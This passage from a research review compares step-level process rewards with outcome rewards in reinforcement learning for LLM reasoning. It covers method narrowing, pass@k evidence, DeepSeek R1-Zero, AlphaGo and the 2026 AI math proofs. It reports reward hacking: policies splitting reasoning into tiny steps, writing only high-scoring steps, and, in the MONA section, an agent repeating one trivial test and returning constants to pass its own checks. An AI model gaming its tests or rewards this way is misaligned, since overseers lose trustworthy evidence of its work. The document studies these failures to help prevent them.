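VPPO had the best pass@1 for all three models and beat the outcome-only run at pass@128 each time. On two of the models, its pass@128 was also higher than that of a method designed to raise pass@k. But the two exams together have only 60 problems, so one problem equals 1.7 percentage points, and VPPO's lead over the outcome-only run is 1.5 to 4 problems. For the instruction-tuned model, VPPO was slightly behind at pass@8 and pass@16.

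The result that looks most like narrowing came from training Qwen3-4B-Base with the share-of-correct-steps reward. Its pass@1 matched the outcome-only run's, but its pass@128 was 5.5 points lower and below the untrained model's. The other models did not show this pattern, and on the instruction-tuned one this reward led to a higher pass@128 than the outcome-only run. Every correct solution also receives the full reward, so the PRM could not have penalised an unfamiliar method that reached the right answer.

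Averaged PRM scores also did badly in a second study. In *PRPO*, Ding, Lv and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition problems with eight rollouts per problem. Adding the average score raised accuracy on MATH from 69.8% to 71.0% but lowered pass@128 on AIME 2024 from 63.3% to 53.3%. Average single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024 also fell, from 17.8% to 9.7%, so the lower pass@128 reflects a general decline on these problems rather than narrowing.

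The same experiments included PURE, the method from *Stop Summation* that uses the lowest step score. PURE matched or beat the outcome-only run at pass@128, even though one false rejection can severely lower a solution's score, which should make PURE especially prone to narrowing. The two runs tied on AIME 2024 (63.3%), and PURE scored higher on AIME 2025 (44.8% against 41.4%) and on a set of 40 easier competition problems (97.5% against 92.5%). These figures are noisy. The outcome-only run's score on AIME 2025 fell from 37.9% at pass@32 to 27.6% at pass@64, although a true pass@k can never fall as k increases.

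A third comparison also favoured a combined reward. Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with PROGRS. This method adds PRM scores to an outcome-based advantage, after subtracting the average score of the group's wrong solutions from each wrong solution's score. With eight rollouts per problem, PROGRS reached 74.9% on MATH-500, while an outcome-only run with sixteen reached 69.7%. PROGRS generally stayed ahead at pass@5 and pass@10, and its entropy fell more smoothly during training.

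### Collapse and exploitation

When step scores are the only reward, training can fail completely. Ding and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way and found that its responses grew shorter and eventually became meaningless strings. They suggest that low scores early in a solution can outweigh a high score later. For example, if 20 tokens have an average advantage of −0.1 and the next one has +1, the total is −1. Updates then make the policy less likely to reach the good token, which favours stopping early. Ding and colleagues describe their proof of this as incomplete.

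Conventional methods disappeared along with unfamiliar ones in this collapse, so it is not narrowing. A related failure does involve something like false rejection. In one experiment, Ding and colleagues normalised step scores by the mean and standard deviation of the current rollouts. Accuracy rose, then fell to almost zero from the sixth epoch (pass through the training data). They attribute the fall to essential steps with slightly lower scores becoming outliers once most steps score highly.

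If the current steps score 0.95 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.02, a valid step that scores 0.85 gets an advantage of −5. Under the fixed scale that Ding and colleagues adopted instead, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.289, the same step gets +1.2. A slightly lower score for an unfamiliar step could become a severe penalty just because the policy has improved at everything else. In this run, however, the policy lost its ability to solve problems by any method.

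Other failures come from reward hacking. In the *Stop Summation* example, the model wrote only high-scoring thinking steps. The first version of VPPO rewarded everything before the first error, and the policy learned to split its reasoning into many tiny steps so that more of the text came before the error. Liu and colleagues countered this by leaving the last part of the valid prefix unrewarded, up to the length of the prompt.

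PROGRS's treatment of wrong solutions addresses a similar weakness. Without it, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 74.9% to 67.8%, below the 68.4% of an outcome-only run with the same number of rollouts. Answers also became longer on several benchmarks, growing from 1,157 to 1,274 tokens on AIME 2025. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues attribute this to text that the PRM scores highly but that does not lead to correct answers.

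Their printed example shows that exploitation can favour a conventional method. The problem asks for the largest value of

(wx + xy + yz) / (w² + x² + y² + z²)

for positive numbers. The policy assumed that all four numbers are equal, a natural guess in problems of this type, and answered 3/4. The true maximum is (1 + √5)/4, or about 0.81. The PRM still gave the solution 0.736, while the group's wrong solutions averaged 0.643. Here the verifier accepted a familiar but invalid move, so training on its raw score would encourage that move without any false rejection. Subtracting the group's average leaves a bonus of only 0.093.

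### Rewarding steps that match one solution

A verifier that compares each step with a reference solution should narrow a policy more than any other kind, since it gives no credit for calculations missing from the reference. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, used this kind of verifier to train Qwen2.5-0.5B on grade-school word problems. The reward was the share of steps whose results matched an intermediate calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference.

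If 12 boxes each hold 8 pencils and 5 pens, the reference solution for the total number of items might be 12 × 8 = 96, 12 × 5 = 60 and 96 + 60 = 156. A solver who calculates 8 + 5 = 13 and 12 × 13 = 156 has a shorter valid solution, but it scores only 0.5 because one of its two steps matches the reference. A copy of the reference scores 1.

| Reward | Accuracy on the test set |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 33.1% |
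| Outcome only | 53.8% |
| 10% steps, 90% outcome | 49.3% |
| 50% steps, 50% outcome | 57.4% |
| 90% steps, 10% outcome | 61.1% |
| Steps only | 63.7% |

The reward tied most closely to one method produced the highest accuracy. For a very small model on easy problems, learning one reliable method may be more useful than knowing several. Palandye and colleagues measured accuracy with one sample per question, so their results do not show whether the model lost its other methods.

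The steps-only reward also failed to produce the sound reasoning that step scoring is meant to encourage. On a sample of 45 questions, only 22% of the steps-only policy's solutions were logically well formed, compared with 40% for the outcome-only policy and 56% for the untrained model. The abstract states the reverse. The steps-only policy's solutions also differed most in length from the reference solutions, by 6.5 steps on average, and often contradicted themselves. This looks more like exploitation of the reward than narrowing, since the reward checks whether the right numbers appear, not whether the reasoning connects them. Giving the final answer a 10% weight in the reward raised the share of well-formed solutions to 60%.

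### When an outcome reward does not protect a method

Most of the successful designs keep an outcome reward, which limits the damage from a false rejection. How much it limits the damage depends on what happens when every rollout in a group is correct.

Suppose a policy samples four correct ten-step solutions under Qiu and colleagues' mixed reward. DataPRM gives every step 1 in three of them, but wrongly gives one unfamiliar step 0 in the fourth. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.95. After GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are +0.58 for the first three and −1.73 for the fourth. An outcome-only reward would produce the same advantages if the fourth answer were wrong. So on a problem that the policy always solves, GRPO penalizes the false rejection as heavily as a wrong answer, because no larger difference in reward raises the standard deviation.

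On a harder problem, the same rejection has little effect. If the group contains one fully accepted correct solution, one correct solution with the rejected step, and two wrong solutions with rewards of 0.4, the correct ones get advantages of about +1.1 and +0.9. The risk of losing a method is therefore greatest on easy problems, where losing it doesn't reduce accuracy. The loss would matter later if a hard problem required that method and the policy had stopped using it.

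PRPO, the method Ding and colleagues named their paper after, has a similar gap. It adds the outcome advantage to each step's normalised score. A step that scores 0.2 contributes −1.04. If half the solutions in the group are correct, a correct solution's outcome advantage is +1, which nearly cancels the penalty. If all of them are correct, the outcome advantage is zero and the step keeps its −1.04.

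VPPO avoids this problem because it does not use the PRM when the answer is correct. A false rejection can still remove partial credit from a failed attempt that uses an unfamiliar method, but all correct solutions receive the same reward. This may help explain VPPO's high pass@128, but it cannot be the whole explanation, since the share-of-correct-steps reward has the same property and did worse.

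### What entropy and pass@k can show about methods

Qiu, Liu, Ding, Rezaei Ravari, Palandye and their colleagues each compared a model trained with step scores to the same model trained without them. None of them counted the distinct methods in the resulting solutions, so their evidence about narrowing is indirect.

Entropy is especially weak evidence because the choice of method contributes very little to it. The total entropy of a solution is the entropy of the choice of method plus the average entropy that remains once the method is fixed. With ten equally likely methods, the first part is log 10, or about 2.3 nats, which is less than 0.005 nats per token over a 500-token solution. A policy could therefore stop using nine of its ten methods with almost no change in its average entropy per token.

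Qiu and colleagues found entropies of 0.12 and 0.18 per token, a gap of 0.06. Over 500 tokens the gap adds up to 30, about 13 times what the loss of nine methods could explain. Most of it must therefore come from other choices, such as wording, the order of operations or details of the code. Those choices can matter for exploration, and a policy with almost no entropy cannot use many methods. But the policy with the higher entropy may still use fewer methods.

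Pass@k can be more informative if k is large and the problems are well chosen. Three samples seldom include a rare method, so pass@3 is almost useless for detecting narrowing. Pass@k can also rise because the policy carries out its usual method more reliably. If the success rate of a single attempt rises from 60% to 70%, pass@3 rises from 94% to 97% even if the range of methods stays the same.

The best test problems are those that only an unfamiliar method can solve. If pass@128 on these problems fell after training with step scores but held steady after training on outcomes, that would be strong evidence of narrowing.

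## Whether outcome-based training finds methods nobody anticipated

Outcome-based training can reward methods that no labeller foresaw, but the model may never find any. If models trained this way keep to methods that people already know, a step verifier that rejects unfamiliar steps does less harm than the narrowing argument implies.

### DeepSeek's hypothesis and its test

Developers usually train a model to imitate worked solutions before they start reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped that stage for R1-Zero and applied GRPO directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes this choice to the hypothesis that training a model to copy human reasoning patterns would keep it from exploring better, "non-human-like reasoning pathways".

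DeepSeek gave equal weight to the rewards for a correct result and for the right format. It used no trained reward model, for outcomes or steps, because it had seen policies exploit such models in large training runs. The prompt asked for reasoning followed by an answer and gave no advice on how to reason.

Over the training run, average accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. Both figures are well above the average for human competitors.

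These results show that a model can learn to reason well without human labels on its steps or a separate training stage on human-written solutions. They don't show that it learned new methods, but the size of the run suggests which kinds of method it probably learned. Training took 10,400 updates, each on 32 questions with 16 rollouts per question, for about 5.3 million solutions in total. DeepSeek counts this as 1.6 passes through the data, so the policy trained on about 208,000 questions, each once or twice.

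Suppose a method helps on only one of those questions, and the policy uses it in 1% of its attempts there. The whole run includes about 26 rollouts on that question, so the chance that the method appears at all is about 23%. A method that helps on one question in a thousand, used at the same 1% rate, would appear about 53 times over the run. This kind of training is therefore much better at spreading a generally useful habit than at finding a trick that only one question requires.

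### Checking and backtracking

The behaviours DeepSeek reports in R1-Zero are general habits. As training went on, the model's responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it increasingly checked its work, reconsidered earlier steps and tried alternatives. At one point its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. DeepSeek presents these behaviours as strategies the model developed without explicit teaching.

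Checking and backtracking help a solver move between methods but can lead back to the same one, so they are not methods in the sense used here. In DeepSeek's excerpt on the 1981 equation, R1-Zero abandons the quartic, writes of an "aha moment", squares both sides as it did the first time, and proposes to square them again. The excerpt ends there, so it shows a second start on the conventional route and no switch to solving for *a*.

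The habits were probably not new to the model either. People often write "wait" and correct themselves in online discussions of mathematics, and language models learn from large amounts of such text. GRPO raises the probability of only those outputs that the policy samples, so some early rollouts must have contained self-corrections for training to make them common.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* tested this idea on several model families. One of its measures was perplexity, which is low when a model assigns a text high probability. According to its analysis, the base models could already produce the trained models' reasoning. As the AIME results suggest, training can still greatly improve a model's accuracy by making an existing behavior go from one rollout in a hundred to nearly every rollout.

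R1-Zero departed from ordinary human writing by mixing English and Chinese within a single solution. For the later R1 model, DeepSeek added thousands of examples of conversational reasoning and a reward for keeping to one language. That reward slightly lowered performance. But mixing languages is a difference in wording, so it is weak evidence that the underlying ideas were unusual.

### Precedents from Go and chess

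The best evidence that outcome rewards can lead to unanticipated methods comes from board games. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol. On move 37 of the second game, which it went on to win, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge. Some commentators at first took the move for a mistake, and DeepMind put the chance that a human would play it at about 1 in 10,000.

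If a policy used a method with a probability of 1 in 10,000, only 0.16% of groups of 16 rollouts would include it. AlphaGo didn't have to sample the move by luck, because it searched through possible continuations before each move. It had learned to predict human moves and then improved by playing against itself, and a network trained on the self-play results helped it judge the positions it reached in the search. It could therefore choose a move that looked unlikely to an expert if that move led to good positions in the search.

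AlphaGo Zero (Silver et al., 2017) learned without any human games, and its only reward was for winning or losing. It rediscovered many of the standard sequences that Go players use in the corners, and later preferred variations outside traditional play. It won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. A network of the same design, trained to imitate human players, predicted human moves better but played worse. DeepSeek's hypothesis that imitation holds a system back was therefore right in Go.

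Schut and colleagues later tested whether people could learn from what such a system had found. They searched the internal activations of AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, for chess concepts that were unusual compared with human games and that another network could learn from examples. Four leading grandmasters solved puzzles based on these concepts and studied AlphaZero's choices, and all four then did better on new puzzles. Four players are too few to measure the effect precisely, but the result suggests that some of AlphaZero's ideas were unfamiliar to experts and could be explained to them. A human labeller scoring single moves might well have given low scores to some moves based on these ideas.

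### Why games are an easier case

Go has exact rules, and a program can determine the result of every finished game. Self-play also keeps the difficulty matched to the player's strength. However strong the player becomes, it wins some games against a copy of itself and loses others, so it always has something to learn from. A language model usually trains on a fixed set of problems, and it learns nothing from an outcome reward on problems it always or never solves.

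Search gives AlphaGo Zero another advantage. The network learns from the moves that search selects, which are usually better than the ones the network would choose alone. In standard GRPO, the policy learns only from the solutions it generates.

A Go player also has fewer options, with at most 361 places to put a stone. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at each position, and R1-Zero could write up to 65,536 tokens per solution. In *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with length, and they call the long stretches without useful feedback "reward deserts".

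Pretraining makes this huge space manageable by concentrating the policy on text that resembles human writing, which also makes departures from human methods rare. According to *AGPO* (2026), traditional reinforcement learning keeps generating new correct paths and reinforcing them, whereas training with outcome rewards mostly amplifies correct paths that the base model already has.

### Comparing trained models with their base models

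The main evidence for that second claim comes from measuring pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* found that trained models solved more problems than their base models with one attempt per problem but fewer with many.

A test with two problems shows how this can happen. Suppose the base model solves problem A in 40% of attempts and problem B in 1%, and after training it solves A in 90% and never solves B.

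| | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20.5% | 96% |
| Trained model | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is more than twice as accurate in normal use, but it can no longer solve problem B. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, could introduce new reasoning patterns.

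A model whose pass@k falls may still have learned to solve some new problems while losing the ability to solve others, as *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues. (RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is training on answers that a program can check.) After each pass through the training data, the paper retested the model on problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. A non-trivial share became solvable, both among problems like those in training and on a separate benchmark. As training continued, losses on other problems increasingly offset these gains.

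Some of the apparent gains may be luck. If the base model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, it has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. A second set of 256 attempts would then succeed at least once 23% of the time without any training. A fair comparison would give the base model a second set of attempts too. This objection applies less to the paper's other experiment, which trained only on the hardest group of problems and raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Continuing to train on problems the policy can already solve may therefore cause much of the harm.

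Longer training is another possible answer. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU-hours on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following. To keep entropy from collapsing, they skipped problems that the policy always or never solved, allowed larger increases in the probability of unlikely tokens, and kept a small KL penalty. They periodically replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the policy so that the penalty would not hold the policy close to its starting point. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes token choice more random, only delayed the collapse.

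Pass@1 improved by 14.7% on mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles. These gains show that training can keep improving a model for much longer than developers might expect. But a rise in pass@1 could come from new methods or from more reliable use of old ones. The starting model had also learned from the solutions of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, so it began with patterns taken from that model.

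A policy may be able to use a method that never appears during training. In *The Model Knows Another Way*, Cui, Long and colleagues (2026) studied problems on which every rollout in a group failed. They found that these failures don't necessarily mean the model lacks the ability, because its samples often cluster around one dominant strategy when it could also use others. Their technique for switching strategies improved results for Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, but it recovers methods the models already have rather than inventing new ones.

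*Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) argues that an outcome reward can implicitly credit good reasoning strategies without any step labels. It also constructs a case in which training teaches a strategy that is correct on the training problems but fails when the problems change. An outcome reward scores such a strategy the same as one that works more widely, unless the training problems include cases where the two give different answers.

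### Diversity loss during outcome training

Comparisons of finished models do not show when the loss occurs. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, counted how many training questions two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, had each solved at least once during training. They compared each count with the number of questions the unchanged base model solved with the same number of samples.

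At first, training solved additional questions faster than plain sampling did. Later it fell behind, and eventually it had solved fewer in total. This happened on the training questions, so it was not a failure to transfer to unseen ones.

The policy gave fewer distinct answers to unsolved questions than the base model did. This is surprising because unsolved questions provide no signal, so the change must come from learning on other questions. Song, Kempe and Munos conclude that the policy's answers become less varied on questions it can solve and that this tendency spreads to the rest.

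The measure counts distinct final answers, not methods. Giving fewer distinct answers to an unsolved question is not harmful in itself, since every answer so far is wrong. The harm is that the model solves fewer questions. An outcome reward on easy problems can reduce exploration on hard ones even without a step verifier, which matters for the argument that step verifiers cause narrowing.

### How an equally rewarded method disappears

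The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty implies that two correct methods should keep their original odds relative to each other under an outcome reward. Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026) argue in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* that methods disappear anyway because each update uses only a small sample.

One simple model had 300 possible responses. Two sets of 20 correct responses represented two methods, and the other 260 responses were wrong. Training used a GRPO-style update on groups of 8, 16 or 32 rollouts. Both methods earned the same reward and each started with about 48% of the probability, but their probabilities diverged during training, generally by more when the rollout groups were smaller.

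The drift starts by chance. Suppose a group of 16 contains ten correct solutions by one method, five by the other and one wrong answer. All 15 correct solutions get the same advantage, but ten reinforce the first method and only five reinforce the second, so the first method is more likely to dominate the next group too.

Li and colleagues also ran 900 trials in which the second method had 20, 10 or 5 responses. They called a method under-sampled when a group would contain fewer than one example of it on average. At least one method became under-sampled within 1,000 updates in 832 of the trials (92.4%). It recovered within the next 200 updates in only 2.6% of those 832 trials.

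The recovery rate is low because most groups of rollouts don't include the rare method. When the quadratic in *a* has a 1% share, it is missing from about 85% of groups of 16 rollouts (0.99¹⁶), and training on those groups can reinforce only the other successful methods. Even if its share stays at 1%, there is about a 20% chance that it will be missing from ten groups in a row.

A rare method can fall further behind a common one even without sampling noise. Suppose a policy stores one adjustable number, a logit, for each method and changes it in proportion to the method's probability times its advantage. If 49% of solutions use the conventional method correctly, 1% use the unfamiliar one correctly and 50% are wrong, with advantages of +1, +1 and −1, then one update with a step size of 1 adds 0.49 to the conventional method's logit and 0.01 to the unfamiliar one's. The odds between them go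 from 49 to 1 to about 79 to 1. A real network doesn't store methods separately, so the figures are only illustrative, but the shift toward the conventional method matches what researchers observe.

A step verifier can therefore be responsible only for losses beyond those that outcome training would have caused anyway.

### Rewarding rare correct solutions

Developers can change an outcome reward so that it favours variety. Song, Kempe and Munos added a bonus for answers that the policy had seldom given to a question:

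bonus = min(1, 1/√N),

where N is the number of times the answer has appeared. The bonus alone helped on training questions but did not consistently help on test questions. They got better results by subtracting a constant. With a constant of 0.5, an answer earns a positive bonus until its fourth appearance and a negative one after that. Another version penalises repeated answers within a group. Both improved accuracy and reduced the loss of diversity.

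These bonuses depend on the final answer, so they don't protect a rare method that reaches a common answer. Factoring the quartic and solving for *a* both give (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2 and would earn the same bonus. The bonuses help with hard problems, where a new answer may be the first correct one.

In *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) reward a set of k rollouts if at least one is correct. With 16 rollouts and k = 4, their formulas give each correct solution the following advantages.

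| Correct rollouts out of 16 | Ordinary GRPO | Pass@4 as the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | +1.73 |
| 8 | +1.00 | +0.20 |
| 13 | +0.48 | 0 |

Once 13 of the 16 rollouts for a problem are correct, any four must include a success, so training on that problem stops. This limits how much training reinforces methods that already work. Chen and colleagues report that pass@k improved and pass@1 did not fall. But two correct rollouts in the same group still receive equal credit, whether or not they use the same method.

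DIVER, by Hu and colleagues, comes closer to rewarding the solution method itself. It gives each correct solution a bonus based on how much its text or formulas differ from the rest of the group's. Suppose all four solutions in a group solve the 1981 equation correctly, three by factoring and one by solving for *a*. If only the fourth gets a bonus, GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives it an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58, however small the bonus is. The same division can turn one false rejection by a step verifier into a severe penalty, but here it helps the rare method.

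DIVER raised pass@32 on the 2025 AIME by 6.7 points, or two problems out of 30. Its bonus can favour one correct solution over another because the potential does not return to zero at the end of a solution, although Hu and colleagues present the bonus as potential-based shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged. Wrong solutions get no bonus, so they can't earn more reward than correct ones. Unusual notation or a superfluous formula could also earn a bonus.

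Li and colleagues tried a different approach, called TAR. Before training, they sampled 128 solutions to each problem from the base model and stored up to three correct ones that differed in meaning. During training, TAR trains the policy on a stored solution only if the policy has become less likely than the base model to produce it. This can restore a method that no longer appears in any rollout, which a bonus cannot do.

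The table compares TAR with several other remedies, using averages over six mathematics benchmarks for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The last column is the share of equations that were unique among eight responses to a problem.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Unique equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.7% | 59.9% | 48% |
| GRPO | 37.9% | 60.2% | 40% |
| Larger reward for unlikely correct solutions | 23.8% | 56.5% | 29% |
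| Bonus for variety within the group | 33.0% | 56.4% | 54% |
| Entropy bonus on correct solutions | 38.5% | 59.1% | 49% |
| TAR | 41.2% | 61.1% | 43% |

Directly rewarding unlikely solutions performed poorly in these tests, although Li and colleagues ran the rival methods themselves, mostly with the settings recommended by each method's developers. Varied output can also be mostly wrong. When they trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model with the entropy bonus, 99% of its equations were unique, but its pass@1 was only 5.3%. TAR improved pass@8 only slightly over GRPO, and it was tested only on these two small models. It preserves methods that the base model can already use successfully, so it doesn't help the model discover methods that the base model never finds.

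### Mathematical proofs in 2026

In 2026, AI systems began to solve research problems in mathematics that had been open for decades. A model cannot repeat a known solution to an unsolved problem, so these proofs are the best place to look for new methods in language-model reasoning.

The case mathematicians have examined most closely is the unit distance problem, which is to find how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In 1946, Paul Erdős conjectured that for any fixed δ above zero, the maximum grows more slowly than n^(1 + δ). OpenAI announced in May 2026 that one of its models had disproved this by constructing sets of points with more such pairs. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) explains that the construction used class field towers, which come from algebraic number theory, a field developed for different purposes. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist,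 wrote that he would have recommended the result to a leading journal without hesitation if a person had submitted it.

The new element was the use of existing number theory on a problem about points in a plane. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), mathematicians confirm that the original AI proof was valid and add that people then improved it significantly. One contributor at first mistakenly thought that the model had proved Erdős's bound, which had seemed to need "a further major idea", and he spent that evening wondering whether AI would soon end his profession.

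An unusual combination of known techniques can still be a new method if it solves problems that neither part solves alone. Within a week, human researchers had adapted this combination to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*.

A second system seems to have found the same idea. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a run in which agents based on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on the problem without internet access and arrived at the central structure of OpenAI's solution. The run took 15 rounds, and the system carried partial results, objections and failed attempts from each round to the next. This accumulated search is more like AlphaGo's than a single rollout. The run came after OpenAI's announcement, so the researchers at least knew the problem was within reach.

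OpenAI's next major claim, in September, was that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. In The Straits Times' *What AI means for the fate of mathematics* (2026), Benjamin Antieau of Northwestern University said that the AI had followed an approach mathematicians had been developing for many years. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford said that AI had not yet made "leaps of creativity that really involve creating new mathematics". Two mathematicians working on the problem questioned whether OpenAI had used their ideas, and the company denies that it did.

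Both assessments came before 6 October, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) quotes Alex Kontorovich as saying that one result, about the Riemann zeta function, would be worthy of "an instant Fields Medal" if a person had proved it. His comment is about the strength of the result, not the novelty of the technique.

Nobody yet knows how new the techniques in most of the manuscripts are. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) predicts that mathematicians will need years to work out what the breakthroughs are and how the agents reached them. Formal code accompanies 127 of the solved problems, but OpenAI published the agents' internal reasoning for only ten. The company gave the agents about 4,000 problems and did not disclose which ones they failed to solve. Mint's *Why are mathematicians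 concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* adds that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day and revised 14 others.

Unclear writing makes the proofs harder to assess. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) includes a mathematician's account of a colleague who found the paper on a favourite problem so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. A proof that nobody can follow may contain a new idea, a familiar idea in an unfamiliar form, or a mistake. Formal checking can rule out the mistake but does not identify the idea. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Anders Hansen and his team found that the Navier–Stokes paper did not correspond to its Lean code. OpenAI suggested that its models might have produced two distinct proofs.

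An argument can also look original because a paper doesn't credit its source. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* describes an OpenAI paper on packing spheres in spaces of 1,000 or more dimensions. The proof depended on an argument that was presented as original but had first appeared in a 2016 paper by a mathematician named Miller and a collaborator. The improved bound may still be new, but readers can't infer from a missing citation that the method is new too.

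None of this evidence ties the proofs to outcome rewards. *Automation Without Understanding* describes the unit distance model as a general-purpose reasoning model, and OpenAI has not released the model behind the October manuscripts. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the company says nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. Andrew Sutherland of MIT advises treating that claim as unverified until others can replicate the results. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, OpenAI said that an earlier model, which reached gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, drew on advances in reinforcement learning, but that doesn't establish how the company trained its 2026 models or which rewards it used.

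The distinction between outcome rewards and step verifiers is also less clear for proofs. A program can grade a numerical answer to a competition problem without checking the reasoning, but a proof consists of its reasoning, so rewarding correct proofs requires a person, another model or a formal checker such as Lean to examine the argument. If OpenAI rewarded its models for writing proofs, one of these may have judged the steps, in which case the unit distance construction could be an unfamiliar method that a step verifier accepted.

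## What is gained by keeping a model to methods its checker understands

A model that earns a high reward in an unexpected way may have made a discovery, as OpenAI's model did with the unit distance problem, or it may have found a way to get the reward without doing the task. Mathematicians can tell which by checking the proof. Many other tasks have no such check, so some researchers want to limit models on those tasks to methods their overseers understand, even if the models miss some discoveries as a result.

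### Approval in place of results

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, proposes a way to train a model to keep to methods its checker understands. The method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to work.

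In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose the action a in situation s that maximises

r(s, a) + expected sum of later rewards.

MONA replaces the later rewards with a forecast:

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a).

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the task's chances of success. The overseer gives approval without waiting for the result. Because later rewards never count towards earlier actions, the agent gains nothing by preparing a trick that would be rewarded only later. It can still learn long plans, but only from steps the overseer expects to help.

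Most training with step verifiers lacks this protection. It adds the step scores to the later rewards, so the policy learns to use any method whose steps look good to the verifier and lead to a high final reward. A step verifier alone therefore doesn't restrict a policy to methods the verifier understands.

How tightly MONA restricts the agent depends on how the overseer makes the forecast. In the strictest version, overseers estimate how well they could finish the task themselves after the action. Suppose an overseer working on the 1981 equation would succeed 60% of the time after a conventional step and 3% of the time after the switch to solving for *a*. The approvals are then 0.60 and 0.03, so the agent learns the conventional step even if it could succeed every time with the other method. In a looser version, overseers estimate how useful the action would be if the agent itself carried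 on. Farquhar and colleagues expect the looser version to be the right choice in many cases, because people can often evaluate a plan that they couldn't have produced.

Even under the strict version, the agent can outperform the overseer, and therefore a perfect imitator of the overseer. If the forecasts are accurate and training works perfectly, the agent earns at least as much reward as the overseer would, because at each point it picks the action with the best forecast.

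### An agent that writes its own tests

In the main experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The code was rewarded for the share of the first copy's own tests that it passed, with a small penalty for length. The test score counted one-tenth as much as the code score. The dataset had 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation.

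Suppose the agent writes ten varied tests and gets the expected output wrong in one. The scoring model gives 1 point for each good test and 0.3 for the wrong one, an average of 0.93. Correct code then fails the wrong test. If the agent instead writes the same easy test ten times, it avoids both the lower score and the failure of correct code.

| Reward, ignoring code length | Varied tests, one wrong | One easy test, ten times |
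|---|---|---|
| Writing the tests | 0.093 | 0.100 |
| Passing them | 0.900 | 1.000 |
| Total | 0.993 | 1.100 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the choice of tests with the whole difference of 0.107. MONA credits it with only 0.007, the part that arrives when the agent writes the tests. So in this example MONA makes the incentive to repeat an easy test about 15 times smaller but doesn't remove it.

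After about 500 training steps, the agent trained in the ordinary way usually repeated one trivial test. On a list-sorting problem, every test used the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and the code returned its input unchanged. Later the agent learned to return a constant. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training led to higher measured rewards but worse results on separate, high-quality tests.

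The setting was partly artificial. Gemini could already solve such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement. Without that instruction, ordinary training still led to the trick, while the agent trained with MONA avoided it but learned nothing new. MONA also can't prevent tricks that take a single step, such as code that looks up each expected output instead of calculating it.

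### What the restriction gives up

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a MONA agent will also fail to learn "incomprehensible strategies that happen to be very good". They think AlphaGo's move 37 would be difficult or impossible to achieve with MONA because the move's advantage surprised human experts.

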